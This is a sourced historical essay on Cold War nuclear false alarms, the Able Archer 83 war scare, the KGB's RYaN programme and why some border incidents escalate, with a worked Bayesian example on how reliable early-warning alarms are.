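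According to Brown's report, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon's command centre received data directly from some of the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. Within a minute, officers at both places noticed that the two didn't match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have picked them up were working normally and had detected nothing. The satellites had detected no launches either. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Department of State (1979) told NATO allies that the fighters had turned back within a few minutes and that none had carried nuclear weapons.

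Brown thought the episode offered "considerable reassurance" because people had overruled the computers. But Carter, in a handwritten comment on the report reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, called the error a serious mistake and complained that nobody had told him immediately. David Aaron, a White House aide, wrote that he could not tell from Brown's explanation what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message about the "tremendous danger" of such errors. Carter's officials sent a reply that one State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting.

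### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own displays received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending out.

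The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second came at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. It did this even when it knew the data were doubtful, because aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape a real attack.

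The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter on the incident, describes what happened next. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards they showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. The conference ended after 32 minutes.

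In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that the alarm lasted about three minutes. He may have meant the time officers took to recognise the error, since the alert clearly went on for much longer.

Hart and Goldwater write that the officers stopped believing the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays differed between command posts. The last two signs were a matter of luck, because this fault produced random errors, whereas the simulated attack of 1979 had been coherent.

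The cause was still unknown the next day, when Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that Defense had ordered a review of the whole system. NORAD changed its software to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June it ran the computers in the same configuration as before to look for the fault, and SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles. The new software did not catch the error at once. Bomber crews started their engines again, but the president's command aircraft did not move this time (White House, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, 1980). This alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the situation was very serious and that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

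NORAD then made changes that would help no matter which part failed next. This was sensible because engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again in later tests. NORAD gave the line-checking messages a different format from attack warnings and installed a display of what it was transmitting. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before sending crews to their bombers.

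Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and many more steps lay between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. But Scott Sagan, who also studied the 1962 alarms, argues that the same false alert could have gone worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Such a coincidence was plausible, since in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet exercise with four submarine missiles had led to a threat assessment conference because one missile's projected path looked unusual.

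False alarms can also make people too slow to believe a real warning. Brown raised this risk with Carter, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began while their crews were still trying to trace erroneous data.

### Did anyone wake Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked in Carter's White House. In his account, Colonel William Odom, a military assistant, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems showed no missiles.

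In 2012 the National Security Archive placed this call on 9 November 1979, but that day's alarm came in the middle of the morning, Washington time. Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits the hour of the call much better. It also fits the figure of 2,200, which is the kind of number a chip adding 2s to a row of zeros would produce.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020 make even the June date doubtful. After the June alarm, Odom wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If he was writing to Brzezinski, as he usually did, the remark is strange, because the June date would mean that he had telephoned Brzezinski three times that night.

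Odom certainly received one such call himself, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon told him that a missile from a submarine was about to land off Oregon. He told Brzezinski the experience was "chilling", and wondered how to use his remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Odom explained in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three radars on the west coast had reported the launch with high confidence. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

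Gates's story may therefore combine several incidents. The hour and the 2,200 missiles match the June 1980 alarm, but the explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, comes from the November 1979 alarm. Brzezinski may still have received a call on one of those nights, but the story is poor evidence that either alarm came within a minute of reaching the president.

### Petrov's five missiles

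Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. It was a tense autumn, some weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. A siren sounded, and the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflected from clouds probably caused the alarm. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above the Earth and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the Malmstrom missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds, above most of the atmosphere's absorbing effect, could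 then reflect sunlight straight into the infrared sensors, where it resembled the heat of a rocket. The number of reported missiles rose as more clouds caught the light. The paper calls this explanation a guess, but it fits the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in a different orbit the following year, to view the same fields from a second angle.

Petrov believed the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and he reported the alarm as false. His superiors later investigated his conduct, and he thought they were trying to blame him for the faults of a system they had rushed into service.

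Pavel Podvig doesn't doubt Petrov's account or the quality of his decision, but he disputes the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. That claim assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning, as American plans allowed. In Podvig's view, Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The early-warning system could lead at most to a preliminary command, which would prepare the forces to retaliate. They would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. During the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards launching while an attack was still in progress, but that too would have required some warheads to land first.

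Petrov also would not have been the one to decide whether to retaliate. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and there were at least three more levels above his centre. Podvig is confident that someone at one of those levels would have recognised the error.

This is a persuasive case that a launch was unlikely that night, but it is less reassuring about steps short of a launch. A preliminary command would have made Soviet forces readier to fire, and American officers might have noticed, since each side was watching the other closely. Podvig himself says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov didn't know either, so his decision deserves the same praise whichever account is right.

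### The rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They saw a large multistage rocket rising from an area where American submarines might operate.

Even a single rocket seemed a plausible threat because planners on both sides worried that an attacker might first explode one warhead high above the ground to blind the enemy's radars, then send the main attack. That possibility also weakens Petrov's reasoning. The rocket alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that links a Russian president to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes the radar crews could tell that the rocket was heading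 away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was the closest any leader has come to ordering a nuclear launch, as some writers claim. Relations with the United States were fairly friendly, and Russia's satellites detected no sign of an attack from the American missile fields. The briefcase story came from Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had an interest in appearing in command. The briefcase is also only a means of consultation, so its activation shows that the alarm reached Russia's leaders, but not that any of them believed it. Accounts differ on whether Russian forces raised their readiness.

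Podvig's argument about 1983 applies only partly here, because Russia had inherited forces designed to respond faster than those of Petrov's time. The simpler objection is that a president who sees one rocket outside a crisis, with no second launch, has very little reason to fire.

### What an alarm is worth

Slemon, Petrov and the officers at SAC were all asking how likely an attack was, given that a machine had just reported one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it gives a false alarm that day, then:

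P(attack given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million such days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though the sensor seems excellent.

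Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100. The same alarm from the same sensor now has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. This is the main reason that people's calm handling of false alarms in quiet periods is rather weak evidence of how they would handle one in a crisis.

A second sensor can make an alarm more believable by as much as a crisis does. If another sensor of the same quality, with entirely separate faults, also reports an attack on a quiet day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Over those ten million days, both sensors would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would give false alarms on the same day only about ten times.

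| Chance of attack beforehand | Evidence | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One sensor gives an alarm | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | One sensor gives an alarm | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two independent sensors give an alarm | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two sensors give an alarm, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | One sensor gives an alarm; a second, independent one detects nothing | 9% |

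The fourth row shows how much even a few shared faults weaken the evidence from two sensors. If one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that affects both, they would give false alarms together on about 1,000 of the ten million days instead of ten. When both gave an alarm, there would be an attack only about 9 per cent of the time. The calculation for independent sensors multiplies two small probabilities (1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000), which is valid only if a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely.

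Real systems break this condition. In November 1979 several command centres displayed the same attack, but they were all repeating NORAD's data, so their agreement added almost no evidence of an attack. Petrov's five missile reports all came from one satellite detecting the same sunlight. A second satellite at the same angle could have made the same mistake, so a view from a different angle was useful. Combining infrared satellites with radar works better, because clouds that reflect sunlight do not produce radar echoes and the moon does not look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared satellite. But the two can still share a computer, a communication line or a piece of test software further along.

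The last row of the table is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when the sensors detected nothing and so revealed that the data were false. The lack of a detection is good evidence only if the sensor would have detected a real attack by then. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a June 1978 alarm from one American radar that officers doubted from the start because it came late in the warning sequence. They traced it to a computer error within seven minutes. Petrov had no such help, because the satellites were there to give warning before the ground radars could. For perhaps the first fifteen minutes of a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing either.

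## Did a NATO exercise nearly start a war in 1983?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Some historians believe that the Soviet Union thought it was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Others think Soviet leaders hardly noticed it. The evidence best fits a view between these two. Soviet air forces in Central Europe took unusual precautions, some apparently involving nuclear weapons, but nobody has found a sign that the leaders in Moscow considered attacking.

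### The autumn of 1983

NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would leave Moscow about eight minutes' warning. That fear rested partly on an overestimate of the missile's range. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 km, but it was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990).

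On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace while flying from New York to Seoul with 269 people on board. The head of foreign intelligence at the KGB, the Soviet security service, told an East German colleague that everyone had been convinced the airliner was a spy plane. Petrov's false alarm came later that month, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August.

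Able Archer was the last exercise in a longer series, Autumn Forge, which had used real troops. In Able Archer's scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, NATO fired nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe, and when that failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack. The staff rehearsed something similar every year, but in 1983 they used new message formats and simulated every step from normal readiness to general alert, instead of starting at general alert as they had in earlier years.

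It is unclear how much Washington considered Soviet reactions. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) cites a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, as evidence that the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to avoid alarming Moscow. But McFarlane told the advisory board around the same time that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer.

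### What the Soviet air forces did

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, described the alert in a memorandum he wrote on retiring, *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989). Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order covered all the regiments. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a combination of wartime weapons they had never carried before.

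Perroots took this to his commander, who asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised him to wait, because the evidence did not justify raising it. He had noticed no special tension in Europe and considered the exercise routine. In December, he first saw an intelligence report that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen the report in time.

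Perroots therefore held back partly out of ignorance, and his restraint may have mattered a good deal. According to a KGB officer who spied for Britain, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to come from an alert stage called State Orange. NATO was simulating State Orange when Perroots gave his advice, so a real American alert would have matched the prediction. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* called the Soviet alert "abnormally high". According to the National Security Archive, it also accepted that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences.

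The board adds that Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions. Other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. American analysts missed the pause for days because it overlapped with the holiday marking the Russian Revolution.

The evidence from these moves is limited. American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation, which most analysts would have expected before a Soviet attack on NATO. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) points out that aircraft on alert with jamming pods do not prove that anyone had loaded live nuclear weapons.

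### How RYaN worked

Many accounts of the scare give a central role to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme that looked for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Its name is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". The fear behind it went back to Germany's surprise invasion of 1941, which senior Soviet commanders had lived through. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), the KGB concluded from a computer forecast in early 1981 that the balance of world power was turning against the Soviet Union. That May, Andropov, who then ran the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

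The programme included a watch list. The KGB had no agent who could report an American decision to attack, so it looked for preparations that would follow such a decision. It assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. In February 1983 it sent its London station twenty tasks, including checks on blood banks and on places where officials might shelter. The station had to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing.

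*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, discusses a 1984/85 KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. Officers were to watch for unusually full car parks at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections.

With a list that long, some signs will nearly always be present. Suppose each of the 292 indicators has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for some innocent reason, independently of the others. On average, about six would appear each fortnight, and a fortnight with none would occur roughly once in fourteen years (0.98^292 is about 0.3 per cent). Analysts therefore need to know how many signs, and which ones, would be unusual in peacetime. Schaefer and his co-authors found no evidence that the KGB had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount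 to a warning.

The other part was a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The board reported that the model used 40,000 weighted elements, apparently chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. A heavily censored passage mentions a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no link between the model and military plans, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

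The demand for signs of attack also led officers to report them. Moscow told its stations to send alarming information even if they doubted it. The London officers did doubt it, but they wanted to satisfy headquarters, so they passed on what they could find, often without context or a source. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

In March 1984 the KGB's London station sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. Moscow praised another of the station's reports, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. Both examples date from months after Able Archer, but there is some evidence that the station's reports and Moscow's fears were already reinforcing each other in 1983. Two London officers complained that year that Moscow was wrong about the threat, and thought their station's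 alarmist reports might be partly to blame.

### Were Soviet leaders afraid?

In May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent war, and treated their talk of war mainly as propaganda against Reagan's policies. Perroots's memorandum led the advisory board, an independent body that reports to the president, to reopen the question. After more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, the board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The board had little doubt that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much.

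The board's best argument was that analysts should weigh both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation. But if the Soviet leaders really were afraid and Washington acted as though they were not, the result could have been far worse than if it had mistaken propaganda for fear.

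Miles objects that evidence of what Western officials believed about Soviet fears is not evidence of the fears themselves. He found little sign of alarm in archives in the former Eastern bloc. In September, the East German defence minister had briefed his leader on the exercise and expected it to go much as in earlier years. Rainer Rupp, a spy inside NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

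The Politburo's behaviour is Miles's strongest evidence. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Several senior Soviet officers and officials later said nobody had expected an attack, and one first deputy foreign minister said the exercise had never come to his attention.

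Miles also argues that RYaN could not have caused a scare because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi, the East German security service, that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The list of indicators was not final until 1986. This is good evidence that no finished computer system was issuing warnings in November 1983. It is weaker evidence that the people involved were not alarmed, since KGB stations had been receiving RYaN instructions since 1981. Miles and the board may even be describing different computer systems, an older one that modeled the balance of power and a newer one that processed indicators.

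Miles's explanation of the air alert is less convincing. He says it was a normal response to a large exercise and ended on 9 November, just as the scenario reached nuclear use. But the board says the alert ended on 11 November, and Gordon Barrass, another sceptic, says the nuclear-release part began on 7 November. Miles also wrote before 2021, when the State Department published Perroots's memorandum reporting nuclear preparations in Poland.

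Much of the popular story depends, as Miles says, on Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain. Gordievsky remembered a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun, but nobody has found the telegram. Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert, however, as Perroots stressed, so the evidence for the alert does not depend on his memory.

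Nate Jones of the National Security Archive has argued that the danger was real. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes features that could have looked threatening, including a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers during Autumn Forge. Jones debated the question with Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, in *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017).

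Jones argued that missile units had deployed into the woods during Able Archer, and that Rupp had also said the Soviets were convinced the exercise was cover for a real strike. He added that British intelligence had called the Soviet reaction unprecedented, and that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, had ordered her ministers to consider how to reduce the danger. Barrass replied that nobody had dated the missile deployments and that the missiles could not have reached the Soviet Union. He wrote that the General Staff would have expected a surprise attack to begin with Pershing IIs, which had not yet arrived.

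Later testimony is also hard to rely on. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the General Staff in 1983, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but the board had a report that in 1984 he had called it imminent. A confidential Soviet military article of February 1984, which the National Security Archive published in translation, complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell from preparations for aggression. The article covers the whole year, so it is better evidence of Soviet military concern about exercises in general than of panic over this one.

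Miles is more convincing about what the leaders believed, and Jones about how the air forces prepared. Both can be right, because a commander can prepare for an attack he thinks unlikely. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, doubts that a familiar annual exercise shows much about whether frightened leaders would hold back, and suggests that Petrov's alarm may reveal more. The idea that Moscow was afraid affected Reagan, whether or not it was true. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that someone ought to tell the Soviets nobody intended to attack them.

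### What the closed files could settle

Russia has never given scholars general access to the KGB archives, and Western governments still withhold some of their records. In 2025 the State Department removed Perroots's memorandum from its official history, after an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

| Missing or closed record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Soviet orders for the air alert of 2 November | Did commanders fear an attack, or were they responding routinely to an exercise and a holiday? |
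| KGB telegrams of 8 and 9 November | Did Moscow warn its stations of a possible countdown, as Gordievsky remembered? |
| RYaN reports from November 1983 | Did anyone tell the leaders that Able Archer might be cover for an attack? |
| Censored parts of the board's report | Which Soviet units prepared nuclear weapons, and how far did they get? |

The first record matters most because the alert is the best-documented Soviet reaction and the two sides disagree about its purpose. Barrass doubts that the censored Western material would change much.

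### RYaN as a machine for judging intentions

If Jones and the board are right, RYaN shows how an automated assessment can make a fear look like a measurement. The model's score measured Soviet weakness, which is a poor guide to American intentions. A shrinking Soviet economy could have moved the score towards 40 without any change in Washington's plans. The board suspected that a number would appeal to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers. The watch list's reports were not independent, because the officers who sent them were all answering the same demand. Ten reports could therefore provide little more evidence than one, much like the displays that repeated NORAD's data in 1979.

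If Miles is right, the main safeguard was that few people trusted RYaN. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought it was a waste of time, and a senior party official in Moscow observed in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese for missiles. If so, the episode offers little evidence of what leaders would do with an assessment they believed, and people may trust today's decision-support systems more than they trusted RYaN.

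Neither reading makes the indicators more reliable. No state had ever prepared a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so the KGB had no example to test them against. Fischer suggests in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that KGB researchers relied instead on lessons from the German invasion of 1941. Other indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, matched how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

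## Why do some incidents set off a war when most do not?

No war followed when Soviet gunners shot down a U-2 over Cuba, when NORAD's screens falsely showed a missile attack, or when Soviet aircraft went on alert during Able Archer. On 28 June 1914, however, Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo, and within six weeks five great powers were fighting. The injured government's existing beliefs about its rival explain more of this difference than the size of the incident, which explains little.

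### Did Sarajevo cause the war or only date it?

One view is that triggers are interchangeable. In 1965, after the Vietcong attacked an American barracks at Pleiku, the US national security adviser McGeorge Bundy recommended sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Lebow recounts in *Contingency, catalysts and nonlinear change* (2007) that Bundy later compared such attacks to streetcars, because another was sure to come along. On this view, Austria wanted to fight Serbia and would have found another occasion if Princip had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria's ultimatum gives this some support, because it was written so that Serbia would probably refuse. Levy, in *The role of necessary conditions in the outbreak of World War I* (2007), thinks Austria might have created another pretext if Serbia had accepted everything.

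Lebow disagrees, arguing that wars need a trigger and that the right one may not come in time. One of Princip's accomplices had already failed to kill the archduke that day, and Princip got his chance because the motorcade took a wrong turn and the car stopped in front of him. The murder also came when leaders in both Germany and Austria, for largely separate reasons, thought their positions would worsen if they waited. Germany's chancellors had refused the generals' demands for war in 1905 and 1912. Lebow thinks the murder probably made Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, willing to risk one.

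Levy and Mulligan (2021) ask why the crisis of July 1914 led to a great-power war when those of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 did not, although conditions were similar. Part of their answer is that the victim, Franz Ferdinand, had been the most powerful advocate of peace in Vienna. His assassination gave Austria a grievance and removed the man most likely to argue against acting on it.

The two views are closer than they look, because a war can be likely in the long run and still depend on a particular trigger. Counting 1914, one in five of these crises led to a great-power war. At that rate, three more crises would have had about an even chance of producing one (1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent), though five cases are far too few for a real estimate. Delay might also have changed the odds. German generals feared the army and railway reforms that Russia expected to finish by about 1917, after which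 a quick German victory would have looked much less plausible.

Historians also dispute whether anyone meant to start the larger war. In the "inadvertent war" account, alliances and mobilisation timetables drew governments into a conflict that nobody wanted. The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects this, arguing that leaders knew general mobilisation meant war and ordered it anyway. Levy distinguishes the main interpretations by what each says German leaders preferred.

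| Interpretation | German leaders' preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Inadvertent war | Negotiated peace or a local Balkan war, continental war, world war |
| Fritz Fischer, a German historian | Continental war, local war, negotiated peace, world war |
| Levy | Local war, continental war, negotiated peace, world war |

All three ranked world war last. Levy's explanation is that Bethmann gambled on Britain staying out, at least at first. On 29 July the German ambassador in London reported a plain warning that Britain could not stand aside if France was involved. Before dawn the next day, Bethmann was urging Austria to accept mediation and halt its army in Belgrade.

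Trachtenberg attributes this reversal to news, also on the 29th, that Russia was about to mobilise part of its army. Levy's reading of the telegrams is more convincing. Bethmann had described the Russian step as "far from meaning war", and he stopped trying to shift the blame onto Russia only after the British warning arrived. But Trachtenberg's larger point still holds, because Bethmann could see a world war coming and briefly tried to prevent it, so he was not bound by a timetable. The war fits the definition of inadvertent escalation better than accidental escalation. This judgement may not last, since 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century in which every consensus has been short-lived.

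### Border crises between nuclear powers

Nuclear powers have had provocations at least as bloody as Sarajevo without a general war.

| Incident | How the other side read it | First major military reply | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ambush on Zhenbao Island, March 1969 | Unprovoked aggression | 13 days | A meeting of premiers, then talks |
| Pakistani seizure of posts near Kargil, found in May 1999 | Militants, then Pakistani soldiers | About three weeks | Indian advances and American pressure |
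| Suicide bombing at Pulwama, February 2019 | Terrorism backed by Pakistan | 12 days | Pakistan's return of a captured pilot |
| Shootings at Pahalgam, April 2025 | Terrorism backed by Pakistan | 15 days | A ceasefire, with American help |
| Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022 | An unexplained violation of its airspace | None | India's admission of an accident |
| Missile in Poland, November 2022 | Possibly a Russian strike | None | Tracking data |

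China and the Soviet Union both claimed Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri river. Chinese soldiers killed about thirty Soviet border guards there on 2 March 1969, apparently to warn Moscow against putting pressure on the border. Soviet leaders saw China as a reckless neighbour with a new nuclear arsenal, and they retaliated with heavy artillery on 15 March. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong a few days later, the Chinese operator refused to connect him. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

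Kosygin met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and they agreed to negotiate. China's leaders still suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their forces, including nuclear missiles, on alert.

At Kargil, Pakistan deliberately obscured who was fighting. Its soldiers, posing as militants, crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts over the winter. India took weeks to understand whom it was fighting. It began air strikes on 26 May but forbade its aircraft to cross the line, which gave Pakistan a simple way to tell that India was not starting a wider war. Several hundred soldiers died on each side before President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw the remaining troops in July.

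In 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. Indian aircraft then bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. The next day Pakistan carried out air strikes, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, while an Indian air defence crew shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that each side believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons. Villagers had beaten the pilot when he landed, but he survived, and Pakistan sent him home on 1 March. The crisis would have been much harder to end if he had died.

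### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Witnesses said the attackers had picked out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, and the fighting that followed was the worst between the two countries since the Kargil war, according to *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025). Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs the conflict.

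India had released little evidence connecting Pakistan to the group responsible, but most foreign governments accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. India had retaliated after the last two big attacks, in 2016 and 2019, so the debate in India was over how to strike rather than whether to. Pakistan expected an attack and worked to evacuate buildings that India might hit.

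Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. Two of them were deep in Pakistani Punjab, which India had not attacked since the war of 1971. It also fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time. India avoided Pakistani military targets and called its strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature". This restraint left Pakistan's air defences intact, which may have contributed to India's aircraft losses. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four.

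India had punished Pakistan, and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India, so the crisis could have ended there. But Pakistan's leaders apparently thought they had not done enough to deter another attack. That night, according to India, Pakistan fired drones and missiles at fifteen places. The next morning India attacked Pakistani air defence radars with drones, and described this as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity".

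Pakistan publicly denied its own drone raids, so Pakistanis who believed the denial saw India's reply as fresh aggression. The army's spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who did not believe the denial could object that Pakistan had aimed at fairly small cities while India had hit Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest. India's reply was also less like-for-like than its language suggested, because each radar it destroyed left Pakistan more exposed to a bigger air attack. The raids then spread, and Pakistan targeted 36 Indian locations on 8 May, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

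Drones probably made it easier for India and Pakistan to keep fighting after 7 May. Neither side seems to have flown manned aircraft over the other's territory, so neither could capture a pilot as Pakistan had in 2019, and the early drone raids on India did little damage. Drones may have been safer than bombers, but a government can deny a drone raid more easily, and the denial made it harder for each public to see the other side's next move as a reply. The two countries also soon moved on to heavier weapons.

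On the night of 9–10 May India struck at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. By then, Clary writes, neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was". Either could have justified another round.

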